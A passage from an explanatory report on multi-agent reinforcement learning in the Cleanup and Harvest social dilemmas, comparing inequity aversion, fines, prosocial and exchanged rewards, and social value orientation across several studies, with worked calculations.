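The strength of guilt and envy also depends on how quickly the smoothed rewards fade, which the product γλ determines. Hughes and colleagues don't report its value. Wang, Hughes and colleagues studied the same two games in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (2018) and multiplied the smoothed rewards by 0.975 at each step, so an apple loses half its weight in about 27 steps. The worked examples below assume γλ = 0.975, although Hughes and colleagues may have used a different value.

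### Guilt in Cleanup

When all five agents were averse to being ahead, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste, and the group achieved a high collective return without relying on fines.

Hughes and colleagues explain that cleaning is the quickest way for a guilty agent to reduce its penalty. An agent whose smoothed reward is 4 apples ahead of everyone else's loses 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 reward per step. If it stops eating and nobody else eats either, its lead takes about 27 steps to halve. If it cleans instead, and this lets each of the others eat two more apples, its lead halves as soon as they eat them. Cleaning also keeps the agent away from the apples, so it does not build up a new lead.

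This explanation doesn't cover the start of an episode, when nobody has eaten yet, so nobody is ahead and there is no guilt. Some agents must first clean by chance or to get apples for themselves. Guilt is therefore better suited to reducing free-riding than to getting the cleaning started.

The two steady cleaners' own guilt is unlikely to keep them at the river. An agent that spends most of its time there will usually be behind the harvesters, and guilt applies only when an agent is ahead of another.

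The harvesters' guilt may matter more. Suppose three agents harvest and are ahead of two cleaners. If a harvester eats another apple, it gains 1 but increases its lead over the cleaners, which are half of the other four agents. The extra penalty starts at 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and adds up to about 1 as the lead fades, ignoring discounting and assuming that the harvester stays ahead. The penalty roughly cancels the reward, so the harvester has little reason to compete for the apple. A cleaner that returns to the orchard is then more likely to find apples left, so cleaning brings more reward than it would among selfish agents.

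This would also explain why guilt needs to be widespread. A selfish harvester loses nothing by being ahead, so it would take the apples that guilty harvesters leave. Hughes and colleagues write in one place that guilty agents must make up a large proportion of the group, and in another that the whole group must be guilty. Most of the group clearly has to be guilty, but it is less clear whether a single selfish agent can prevent cooperation.

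### Guilt in Harvest

When all five agents were averse to being ahead, Harvest groups did slightly better than selfish groups on collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. An agent that is ahead in Harvest can stop eating, but it cannot quickly produce apples for the others, as an agent in Cleanup can by cleaning.

A lead is also a poor guide to whether an agent is harming the orchard:

| Situation | Harm to the orchard | Guilt penalty |
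|---|---|---|
| All five agents strip patches at the same speed | Severe | None |
| An agent that is behind everyone eats the last apple in a patch | The patch dies | None |
| An agent picks carefully in a dense region and earns more than the others | Little or none | Yes |

Hughes and colleagues call guilt a noisy signal in Harvest because it depends on the exact locations of the apples, which change quickly. Luck adds more noise. If two agents each have a 10% chance of eating an apple at every step, their smoothed rewards both average 4, but at a typical moment one is about 1.5 apples ahead by luck. On average, each agent loses about 0.04 reward per step to guilt, more than a third of what it earns from apples, even though both harvest in the same way.

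The same luck affects agents in Cleanup, but the difference between an agent that cleans and one that only eats is large and lasting, so it should stand out more clearly from the noise.

### Envy and fines in Harvest

A single envious agent in a group of five was enough to produce a sustainable harvest. It did this by fining agents that over-harvested.

Fining is worthwhile for an envious agent because the agent gives up reward once, and the fine then reduces its envy penalty for a large part of the episode. With α = 5, an agent loses 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 reward per step for each apple by which one rival is ahead. A hit lowers the rival's smoothed reward by 50, and 150 steps later that smoothed reward is still more than one apple lower than it would have been.

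The agent that fires also loses 1 reward, so it falls one apple further behind any of the other three agents that are level with it or ahead. If all three are, it loses another 3.75 in the same step. The hit then brings an immediate net gain only if the target is about four or more apples ahead. An envious agent should therefore fire mainly at rivals with a clear lead, which in Harvest they can build by eating quickly.

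A fine cancels the target's reward from 50 apples, so the target has a strong reason to avoid whatever led to the fine. It might slow down, or keep away from the envious agent and leave nearby apples alone, and either can help the orchard. According to Hughes and colleagues, the fine discourages over-harvesting at the right time and place, while guilt in Harvest gives only a vague signal.

Fines take a lot of reward from the group, 51 in total for each hit. If the threat of fines raised the harvest from 500 to 800 apples per episode, six hits would remove 306 reward and cancel the gain. Hughes and colleagues report both the number of apples eaten and the collective return, which subtracts fines, and the difference is large. They call this form of cooperation "grossly inefficient" and compare it to laboratory experiments in which people also lose a lot to punishment.

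In Harvest, envy clearly protects the orchard. It helps the group as a whole much less, although an envious group still does better than a selfish one.

### Envy in Cleanup

Envy did not increase cooperation in Cleanup. Hughes and colleagues say this is mainly because a fine gives a free-rider no reason to clean. Fines might push agents to try something new, but nothing directs them towards cleaning the river.

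Envy also makes cleaning less attractive to the envious agent. Suppose it cleans the river and a rival eats an apple that grows as a result. If the cleaner is behind that rival, it loses 1.25 reward at once and, ignoring discounting, about 50 in total as the rival's smoothed reward fades. Each additional apple the rival eats adds to this penalty, whereas a selfish cleaner would lose nothing.

It could avoid part of this penalty by fining the harvesters. But fining takes time away from cleaning, and the agent would have to leave the river to reach them. In Harvest, it can fine rivals while still looking for apples.

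### The early-warning argument

The early-warning argument of Hughes and colleagues has five steps:

1. Defection benefits the defector immediately, but its harm to the group comes later.
2. Agents find it difficult to connect an action with a consequence that comes much later.
3. A defector gets ahead of the others soon after it defects.
4. The lead brings an early penalty. A guilty defector loses reward directly, while an envious rival may fine it.
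5. The defector learns to avoid the penalty, and this also prevents the later harm.

If the argument is right, the agents only need to learn that getting ahead is unpleasant or gets them fined, without working out why the orchard collapsed or the river filled with waste.

The first step follows from the definition of an intertemporal social dilemma, although it fits Cleanup only once there are apples to eat. Hughes and colleagues support the second step with research from outside these games, in which delayed consequences made learning slow and unreliable for both animals and learning algorithms.

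The third step is weaker, because a defector gets ahead only if others act differently. If all five agents overharvest apples at the same rate, no one gets ahead and there is no warning. The argument works better for a group that is already cooperating, where a single defector stands out, than for one in which everyone defects. Luck helps somewhat, since it creates small leads even among equally greedy agents, and an envious agent can react to those.

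The fifth step depends on what the agent does to avoid the penalty, because an early warning is useful only if the easiest response to it also helps the group. A guilty agent in Cleanup can clean, which helps the group. A free-rider can avoid fines by staying out of sight. An over-harvester can eat more slowly, but it can also move to another part of the map and strip that instead.

Hughes and colleagues add a separate argument about agents that start out cooperative. Such an agent has to learn how to defect, and it will gain little from its first attempts. If the penalty is larger than these gains, the agent may give up before it discovers how much reward defecting could bring. This argument is more convincing for complicated forms of defection than for over-harvesting in Harvest, where defecting just means eating the nearest apple.

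### Delaying the penalty

To test whether timing matters, the researchers delayed the intrinsic reward from guilt in Cleanup and from envy in Harvest, the two combinations that had worked best. The delay removed the benefit in both games.

The damage done by delaying the penalties is good evidence that guilt and envy work only if they come soon after the behaviour that causes them. Agents with delayed penalties were still penalised for inequality. If the penalties had worked just by making agents care about unequal rewards in general, the delay should have done less damage.

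The delay test does not show that early feedback works by making up for the late harm to the group, because almost any reward is harder to learn from when it arrives late. If Harvest were changed so that over-harvesting hurt everyone immediately, an aversion to inequality might still help by changing which choice gives the most reward, and a delay might still undo that benefit. Comparing a game with late harm to one with immediate harm would separate the two explanations, but the test used only games with late harm.

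Besides removing useful feedback, a delay can discourage the wrong behavior. Suppose a guilty agent gets ahead by eating apples, then walks to the river and starts cleaning. If the penalty for its lead arrives while it is cleaning, training may make the agent less likely to clean. The delayed agents may have failed partly for this reason.

In Harvest, the researchers measured how the delay affected the number of apples eaten, not the collective return. The result shows that envious agents need prompt feedback to protect the orchard, but not whether the group is better off once the reward lost to fines is subtracted.

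Hughes and colleagues write in the text that their results "suggest" that better temporal credit assignment is an important function of inequity aversion. They make a stronger claim in the graph's caption, where they present this as the reason that cooperation improves. The wording in the text fits the evidence better.

### A simple model of guilt

There is a short mathematical model in the supplement to *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), which is a version of the same paper under a different title. The model covers only the next few steps, before defection has had time to do any harm. A cooperator earns c and a defector earns a larger amount, d. Neither amount depends on how many others cooperate, and the group is large.

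If s is the share of the group that cooperates, the average reward is:

R̄ = d − s(d − c)

A guilty defector loses reward in proportion to its lead over this average. Its payoff becomes:

d − β(d − R̄) = d − βs(d − c)

The supplement swaps the two letters, but here β still stands for guilt and α for envy.

A cooperator is not ahead of anyone, so it still earns c. Cooperating pays more than defecting if:

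c > d − βs(d − c)

Moving d to the left and dividing by d − c gives βs > 1, or:

s > 1/β

The size of the temptation to defect, d − c, cancels out, so only the strength of guilt, β, and the share of cooperators matter. With β = 2, cooperating is better once more than half the group cooperates, and with β = 4, once more than a quarter does. If β is 1 or less, guilt never makes cooperating the better choice.

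When β is above 1, the short-term game resembles Stag Hunt. A group of guilty agents can therefore get stuck in either full cooperation or full defection, and what they learn first may determine which. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt works better in Cleanup than in Harvest because early learning produces several cooperators in Cleanup but not in Harvest.

That explanation is plausible for their experiments but may not apply to other versions of the game. The selfish agents in SocialJax cleaned very little and earned a return of zero. If guilty agents started out the same way, too few would cooperate for guilt to have any effect.

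### How can a weight of 0.05 work?

The weight that worked best in the experiments was β = 0.05. Taken literally, the formula implies that cooperation at this weight is worthwhile only if the share of cooperators exceeds 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20, or 2,000% of the group, which is impossible.

Smoothing probably resolves the contradiction. The model leaves it out, but as the earlier example of a single apple showed, small penalties add up while a lead fades. The calculation below, which is not in the 2018 paper, extends this to a steady lead. If an agent earns a steady reward r at every step, its smoothed reward settles at:

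r + γλr + (γλ)²r + … = r / (1 − γλ)

The gap between a defector and a cooperator grows by the same factor. The defector's actual gain, however, is still only d − c per step. Guilt therefore behaves as if its weight were β / (1 − γλ), and cooperating pays if:

s > (1 − γλ) / β

In a group of five, each agent compares itself with four others, so s becomes the share of those four that cooperate. The table shows the effect for β = 0.05:

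| γλ | Smoothing multiplies a steady gap by | Effective weight | Other agents that must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 1 | 0.05 | Impossible |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.5 | Impossible |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1 | Impossible |
| 0.975 | 40 | 2 | At least 3 of 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5 | At least 1 of 4 |

A tiny weight can work, but only if smoothed rewards fade slowly. With Wang and colleagues' decay of 0.975, the effective weight is 2. If 0.975 were λ alone and γ were 0.99, the effective weight would be about 1.4, and a guilty agent would still need three of the other four to cooperate.

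This fits the finding that most of the group has to be guilty. A selfish agent always defects in the model, so a guilty agent can have three cooperating partners only if at least four of the five agents are guilty.

The model fits the two steady cleaners less well. If only cleaning counts as cooperation, each cleaner has one cooperating partner, and with an effective weight of 2 both should stop cleaning. Slower fading does not help, because guilt would then push the three harvesters to clean as well. The model predicts that everyone cooperates above the cut-off and nobody does below it, so it cannot explain a stable division of labour. The cleaners probably continue for a reason the model leaves out, such as the apples they can later eat as a result of their own cleaning.

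Slow fading also delays the full penalty for an agent averse to being ahead, though some penalty applies as soon as it takes the lead. With γλ at 0.975, the penalty for a steady lead reaches about 64% of its full size after 40 steps and 92% after 100. That can still be well before an orchard collapses over several hundred steps. Faster fading would make the penalty build up sooner, but a weight of 0.05 would then be too weak.

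One referee for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, was unsure why the payoffs in a Schelling diagram should form straight lines. Straight lines are a reasonable simplification for the first few steps, because cleaning has not yet had time to affect the number of apples, but not over a longer period. This is especially true in Cleanup, where a few extra cleaners can make the difference between no apples and plenty.

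### Who pays the fines?

For envy, the supplement uses the same short-term rewards but adds the effects of fines. Let a be the strength of the cooperators' envy and p the strength of the punishment that defectors receive. The supplement calls these β_C and β_D. The payoffs are then:

cooperator: c − a(1 − s)(d − c)

defector: d − p(1 − s)(d − c)

Both losses shrink as more agents cooperate, because there are fewer defectors to envy or fine. Cooperating pays more if:

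(p − a)(1 − s) > 1

If p − a is 2, an agent does better by cooperating than by defecting until half the group cooperates. If p − a is 5, the limit is 80%. This pattern, which also occurs in Chicken, may help explain why envy can improve a group that starts out defecting, while guilt can do so only once several agents already cooperate.

Hughes and colleagues assume that p is larger than a, but under their formulas, defecting always gives a higher reward unless p exceeds a by more than 1. A fine of 50 is large compared with the reward for an apple, so this condition may well hold when envious agents fire often and hit the right targets.

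The model assumes, without an explanation, that the heaviest losses from punishment fall on defectors. The supplement gives two reasons why they might. One is that agents may avoid an envious agent by cooperating, which in Harvest can mean leaving its part of the orchard alone. The other is that punishing agents may refrain from hitting each other to avoid retaliation.

The second reason cannot explain the most striking result, in which only one agent was envious. The first is more relevant, but it concerns how agents respond to punishment more than whom the envious agent chooses to punish. An envious agent responds to a rival's rewards, whatever the rival did to earn them. In the earlier example of agents that harvest equally carefully, luck alone would reduce an envious agent's reward by about 3.8 per step, far more than the 0.1 it earns from apples, so it would have a reason to fine a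 lucky rival even if nobody was over-harvesting.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, tested what happens when some agents have a built-in advantage. Their version of Harvest has ten agents and a time-out beam. Each apple is worth 0.5 to five of the agents and 1.5 to the other five, so two agents can behave identically and earn very different rewards.

With inequity aversion, the low-reward agents received such large penalties for being behind that they stopped moving instead of policing the orchard, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues also tried a related method that penalizes agents when their rewards differ from the group's average. Both types then fired successfully about equally often, but the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. The researchers conclude that the low-reward agents were deliberately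 targeting high-reward agents to reduce the gap in rewards.

These agents used a different learning algorithm and a different beam from the 2018 agents, so the result does not show that the 2018 agents fined the wrong players. In the original game, all agents have the same abilities and each apple is worth the same to everyone, so an agent with a large lead is more likely to have been harvesting too fast. This symmetry, rather than envy itself, makes it reasonable to assume that defectors are the ones fined.

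The supplement gives a different explanation for why envy fails in Cleanup, which is that agents learn to punish only if they learn defection before anything else. This is supposed to happen in Harvest but not in Cleanup. The main text's explanation, that fines do not make cleaning attractive, seems stronger because it applies even if agents learn to punish free-riders.

### Limits the researchers acknowledge

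Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit. A free-rider in Cleanup benefits when guilty agents clean or leave apples uneaten, and guilt gives those agents no way to stop the free-riding. Envy offers some protection because envious agents can punish free-riders, but in the 2018 experiments this helped only in Harvest.

One of the NIPS referees asked what inequity aversion was for, given this weakness. The referee argued that a designer who controls every agent could reward them all for the group's total, while giving guilt to only some of the agents in a group would make those agents vulnerable. If the aim was to study how such motives evolve, the referee wanted to see what each type of agent earns in mixed groups. Hughes and colleagues reply in the supplement that they want to understand how cooperation can arise from individual motives, and that a group reward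 would remove that problem by assumption.

Another limit is that the agents respond to past outcomes instead of predictions. For the same games, Wang and colleagues built a variant whose agents compare the rewards they expect in the near future. An agent about to enter a rich patch could then count as ahead before it has eaten anything.

The researchers also had to choose how many agents would be averse and how strongly. Guilt worked only when most of the group felt it, while envy could work with just one envious agent, so a mix that suits one game may fail in the other. Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-picked weights, which set the strength of the aversion, with weights that evolve over many generations of agents.

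Another NIPS referee thought the results looked "cherry-picked", because they came from selected games and settings, but raised the paper's score after reading the researchers' reply. The criticism is still partly fair, because guilt and envy each worked well in only one of the two games, at weights chosen for their good results. The experiments show that an aversion to inequality can produce cooperation, but a designer needs to know what kind of dilemma the agents face before deciding which aversion to give them.

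## Prosocial reward: giving weight to what others receive

An agent with a prosocial reward gains whenever another agent gains, regardless of which one is ahead. Unlike an envious agent, it has no reason to fine a neighbour just for being lucky.

For two agents, the simplest prosocial reward is a weighted average:

Uᵢ = (1 − k) Rᵢ + k Rⱼ

Here Rᵢ is the agent's own reward, Rⱼ is its partner's and k is the weight on the partner. The weight sets how much an apple is worth to the agent, depending on who eats it:

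| Weight k | Type of agent | Value of an apple it eats | Value of an apple its partner eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Selfish | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Partly prosocial | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | Common reward | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | Fully altruistic | 0 | 1 |

With a common reward, every agent learns from the same number, either the group's total reward or its average. Both rank outcomes the same way, because the average is the total divided by the number of agents.

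A weight k above 0.5 on the partner's reward can make the pair worse off. An agent with k = 0.6 would give up five apples so that its partner could have four, because it values its own loss at 5 × 0.4 = 2 and its partner's gain at 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. With k at 0.5 or below, an agent makes a sacrifice only if the total rises.

### Reaching the better outcome in a Stag Hunt

In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) used this weighted average to study how learning agents reach one stable outcome rather than another. They write the weight as α, which this report uses for envy. In their version of Stag Hunt, the safe choice is to forage, and a player who hunts alone does badly.

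The next table uses payoffs like those in their experiments, with a loss of 2 for hunting alone. The last column shows what each outcome is worth to an agent with k = 0.5.

| Agent | Partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff | Value to a prosocial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunts | Hunts | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Hunts | Forages | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Forages | Hunts | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Forages | Forages | 1 | 1 | 1 |

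A selfish agent always gets 1 by foraging. If it believes its partner will hunt with probability p, hunting is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), which is more than 1 only if p is above 0.75. A prosocial agent also counts the harm to a partner it leaves to hunt alone, so it prefers to hunt once p is above 0.375.

Suppose both agents update their beliefs from what they see the other do. If both start above the threshold, each hunts, sees the other hunt and becomes more confident. If both start below it, they settle on foraging. A lower threshold means more starting points lead to the better outcome. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the set of such starting points grows with either player's weight, and that if just one player's weight is high enough, joint hunting is the only outcome learning leads to.

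One prosocial agent is enough because its partner's best response to hunting is to hunt. The prosocial agent then earns 2 from the game itself instead of 1. A designer who controls one agent and cares only about what it earns could therefore do better by making it prosocial.

Their simulations mostly support this. In the two-player game, making one learner prosocial worked almost as well as making both prosocial. With five players, the effect of one prosocial agent depended on who played with whom. It helped a lot if the prosocial agent was in the centre and the other four interacted only with it, but it had little influence when everyone interacted with everyone. In another game, where the success of a joint project depended on the least hard-working of five players, the group coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

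### Why the result does not cover every dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of the report, an agent with k = 0.5 values mutual cooperation at 3 and exploiting a cooperator at (4 + 0)/2 = 2. It values being exploited at 2 and mutual defection at 1, so it cooperates whatever its partner does. But a selfish partner's best response to cooperation is to defect, so the partner earns 4 and the prosocial agent earns 0. If the agent had also been selfish, it would have earned 1.

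The theorem requires a game in which good behaviour by one player makes good behaviour the best choice for the other. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that in a social dilemma a partner may exploit a prosocial agent, so the result for a single prosocial agent does not carry over. If both players are prosocial, the Prisoner's Dilemma does disappear, and with these payoffs any weight above 0.25 is enough.

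This matters for Cleanup, where the studies that identify a cause of defection find that it is greed. When one agent cleans reliably, the others have a reason to stay in the orchard. The cause is less clear in Harvest. SocialJax's diagrams resemble a Stag Hunt, but in Willis and colleagues' diagram for Melting Pot's Commons Harvest, defecting earned more reward than cooperating however many others cooperated.

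Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested a game they call Harvest, which differs from the Harvest described here. Two agents move on a 5 by 5 grid where up to four plants appear at random. A young plant gives 1 point to whoever picks it, while a mature plant gives 2 points to both players. An agent that waits for a plant to mature risks the other picking it first. New plants appear however many the agents have picked, so the agents cannot exhaust the supply. Prosocial agents did better than selfish ones, and having just one prosocial agent often helped, because an agent easily learns to wait when its partner already waits. The game is a Stag Hunt played over time, so these results are not evidence about shared resources that can collapse.

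### Blurred credit and lazy agents

If a designer controls the whole group, exploitation is not a concern, and the designer can give every agent a common reward. This removes the conflict of interest completely but makes learning harder.

A common reward makes it harder for an agent to learn from its own actions, because it mixes their results with everyone else's. Suppose seven agents each have a 10% chance of eating an apple at every step. Over 100 steps, one agent eats about 10 apples, give or take 3, while the group eats about 70, give or take 8. If the agent finds a better route and eats one more apple, both totals rise by one, but the improvement is harder to detect in the group's total because that total varies more by chance. The agent would need about seven times as much experience to detect it equally well.

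Cleaning is different because it benefits everyone. If an agent's cleaning lets each of the seven agents eat one extra apple, the agent's own total rises by 1 but the group's rises by 7. The larger rise is easier to detect, even though the group's total also varies more at random. A common reward therefore makes cleaning easier to learn and efficient apple-picking harder.

The other problem is the "lazy agent". *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) describes how one agent can learn a useful policy while a second learns to do nothing, because the second agent's exploration hinders the first and lowers the team's reward. In the paper's example, two football players learn from the number of goals their team scores. The weaker player's shots usually turn out worse than the stronger player's, so the weaker player learns not to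 shoot and never improves.

Their remedy is to train a network that splits the team's estimated future reward into a sum of parts, one for each agent. Each agent learns from a part that depends on its own observations. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues found that this method beat individual rewards on all three Harvest maps. It did little for Cleanup, where the agents cleaned about 14 river squares, compared with about 110 under a plain common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that a simple sum cannot represent how strongly the agents' actions depend on one another.

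### Reward exchange

Another approach is to stop short of a common reward, so that each agent still has a stronger interest in its own apples. In reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others:

Uᵢ = s Rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × Σ Rⱼ

The sum runs over the other n − 1 agents. The reward one agent gives away goes to the others, so the group's total stays the same. The agents are selfish when s = 1 and have a common reward when s = 1/n.

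*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) defines a game's "self-interest level" as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it is 0.75. When the level is low, players must give one another a large share of their rewards before they prefer to cooperate.

SocialJax describes the amount of exchange by a ratio, which is easier to compare across groups of different sizes. The ratio q is the value to an agent of an apple that one particular co-player eats, divided by the value of an apple that it eats itself:

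q = (1 − s) / ((n − 1) s)

Solving for s gives:

s = 1 / (1 + (n − 1) q)

For the seven agents in SocialJax's Harvest and Cleanup, a ratio of 0.5 gives s = 1/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 0.25, so each agent gives away three quarters of its reward. The table shows the conversion and the returns that Guo and colleagues measured, with standard deviations after ±.

| Ratio q | Share kept | Share to each co-player | Cleanup return | Harvest (open) return |
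|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (individual reward) | 1 | 0 | 0 ± 0 | 67 ± 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1,260 ± 87 | 70 ± 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1,780 ± 340 | 283 ± 42 |
| 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.136 | 1,310 ± 410 | 393 ± 21 |
| 1 (common reward) | 0.14 | 0.143 | 970 ± 90 | 420 ± 35 |

In Cleanup, even the smallest amount of exchange gives a higher return than the common reward, and an intermediate amount gives the highest. In Harvest, the smallest amount achieves almost nothing, and the return keeps rising as exchange increases, up to the common reward.

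The exact position of each peak is less certain. In Cleanup, the runs at 0.5 and 0.75 vary so much that their order could be due to chance, though 0.5 does much better than the common reward. In Harvest, the increase from 393 to 420 is small compared with the variation between runs. Guo and colleagues conclude that the open map needs a common reward because they look for the smallest ratio that reaches 95% of the best return, and 0.75 reaches just under 94%.

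### Why the best ratio differs

An agent that gives others' rewards less weight than its own still gains by eating an apple that a rival would otherwise have eaten. Its gain is 1 − q times the value of an apple, or half an apple when the ratio q is 0.5. In Harvest, the race for the last apple in a patch destroys the patch, but in Cleanup racing for apples does no harm because their regrowth rate depends only on the river.

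The earlier example of five agents and one remaining apple shows how much exchange it takes to stop the race. With exchange, an agent also receives part of whatever its rivals eat:

| Ratio q | Share kept, five agents | Eat the last apple now | Leave it, rivals eat on sight | Leave it, everyone waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 1.1 |
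| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 | 1.1 |

If everyone waits, waiting is the better choice at every ratio. But if the rivals are greedy, as they are once selfish habits have spread, waiting is better only when the reward is close to a common reward. The exact ratio at which waiting becomes better depends on how often rivals pass, so the example explains the shape of the Harvest results but not the particular numbers.

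SocialJax's other two Harvest maps have walls, which reduce the race for apples, so they need less exchange. A ratio of 0.25 raises the return from 71 to 191 on the closed map, but only from 67 to 70 on the open map. A ratio of 0.75 passes the 95% mark on the closed and partnership maps.

In Cleanup, agents need to share much less reward to change a cleaner's best choice. In the earlier example, three of seven agents clean full time and the other four eat a total of 1,000 apples. Under individual rewards, a cleaner earned 0 by staying and 12 by leaving. At a ratio of 0.25, it receives a tenth of every apple the others eat, so it earns 100 by staying. If it leaves, the river soon fills with waste and its reward, including its share from others, is about 10.

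Beyond that point, more exchange mainly weakens the link between an agent's own harvesting and its reward. Another measurement by Guo and colleagues supports this. Agents with the best exchange ratio cleaned about 107 river squares and agents with a common reward cleaned about 110, but the first group earned nearly twice as much. The common-reward agents apparently cleaned enough but made poorer use of it, either because they were worse at collecting apples or because they cleaned at less useful times.

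Lazy agents may also do less harm in Harvest, where one good harvester can look after many apples and every extra agent adds pressure on them. Willis and colleagues point out that their seven agents with a common reward would all have earned more if six had stood in an empty corner while one followed the policy it had learned alone.

Willis and colleagues got a different result for Harvest. They took seven agents that had become selfish in Melting Pot's versions of the two games and lowered s in stages, with five repetitions. In Cleanup, the group's total peaked at s = 0.25, which is equivalent to SocialJax's best ratio of 0.5. In Commons Harvest, it rose from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29, a ratio of only 0.4, and then levelled off. In a second test, agents that had previously only played alone did better at these values than with a common reward in both games.

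Their agents had started out harvesting sustainably and only needed an incentive to do so again, while SocialJax's agents needed an incentive and had to discover restraint at the same time. This probably explains some of the difference, though the maps, episode lengths and networks also differ. If so, the best ratio depends on what agents already know as well as on the game.

Exchange also led agents to specialise. Before it, three of Willis and colleagues' Cleanup agents cleaned at the start of an episode, left as soon as apples appeared and returned only when the apples ran out. After it, in one recorded run, one of them cleaned full-time and ate no apples, so its only reward was its share of what the others earned from theirs.

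### Social value orientation

In reward exchange, another agent's apple is always worth the same amount. Social value orientation (SVO) instead gives each agent a target for how its own reward should compare with the others'. The idea comes from psychology, where it describes how people like to divide resources between themselves and others. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, by Kevin McKee and colleagues at DeepMind, turned it into a training reward.

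The current division of rewards is written as an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

As with inequity aversion, the agents use smoothed rewards, so the angle reflects recent earnings. Some examples:

| Own reward | Others' average | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0° |
| 4 | 4 | 45° |
| 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 2 | 6 | 72° |
| 0 | 4 | 90° |

The second and third rows have the same angle, because only the ratio matters and not how much anyone earns. The agent then learns from:

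Uᵢ = rᵢ − w × |target angle − θ|

Here rᵢ is the reward from the game and w sets the strength of the preference. The agent still gets the full value of every apple it eats, but it receives a penalty for missing its target. For an agent with a target of 90°, each apple it eats gives it a reward but also moves it away from the division it prefers. An agent with a target of 0° differs from an ordinary selfish agent because it loses reward when the others earn anything.

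### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues tested whether a group does better when its members have different preferences. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play HarvestPatch or Cleanup. For each game, 12 populations were uniform, with four populations at each of 0°, 45° and 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with average target angles between 15° and 75° and modest variation within each population (a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°).

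The table gives the average collective return, with the equality score in brackets:

| Population | Average target | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed | 15° | 553 (0.90) | 0 (0.34) |
| Mixed | 30° | 659 (0.94) | 2 (0.40) |
| Mixed | 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
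| Mixed | 60° | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed | 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

Populations in which every agent was altruistic collected the most apples in HarvestPatch, but a few agents ate nearly all of them. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agents have to eat them, and a few specialized in this while most learned to serve the group. McKee and colleagues regard this as a form of the lazy agent problem, because most agents satisfied their preference for giving and neglected the game's own reward.

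Rewards were much more equal in the mixed populations with an average of 75° than among the uniform altruists, and in Cleanup the mixed populations also earned more than three times as much. McKee and colleagues therefore compared median returns, which a few very successful agents cannot inflate. In HarvestPatch, the median was about 1.8 times as high in mixed populations as in uniform ones, and in Cleanup it was about 3.4 times as high.

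These comparisons do not show that diversity itself was responsible. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the best mixed populations differed from the uniform altruists in average target as well as diversity. A uniform population with milder altruism might have done just as well. Comparisons among the mixed populations are more informative. In HarvestPatch, more diverse populations had a slightly higher median when the average target was high. In Cleanup, the researchers found no significant effect of this kind.

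The preferences changed behaviour in sensible ways. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game over 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to spare endangered apples and stayed further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, these agents cleaned more and often left for the river while they could still see ripe apples. More selfish agents tended to wait until the orchard was nearly empty.

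### Why a target of 45° achieves so little

Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison in SocialJax with groups of seven in which everyone had the same target:

| Target | Harvest (open) return | Cleanup return |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 80 | 0.02 |
| 22.5° | 69 | 0.06 |
| 45° | 68 | 51 |
| 67.5° | 238 | 1,060 |
| 90° | 255 | 1,411 |

A target of 45° is halfway between selfish (0°) and altruistic (90°), but it achieved far less than half the benefit of 90°. In Harvest it did slightly worse than 0°, and in Cleanup it achieved less than 4% of the return at 90°. Returns in both games rose sharply only above 45°.

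Calling 45° "prosocial" adds to the confusion. In psychology, according to *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), people with a prosocial orientation want the greatest benefit for the whole group. But as Demir and colleagues note, a target of 45° in the formula above rewards an agent for being equal to the rest of the group.

Agents can easily achieve equality without cooperating. Five agents that strip an orchard at the same speed all have a reward angle of 45°, so a 45° target gives them no penalty. In McKee and colleagues' HarvestPatch experiments, uniform populations with a target of 0° already had an equality score of 0.90. A target of 45° raised it to 0.97, but the return rose only from 588 to 666, so the agents largely achieved the equality they were trained for while everyone's reward stayed low.

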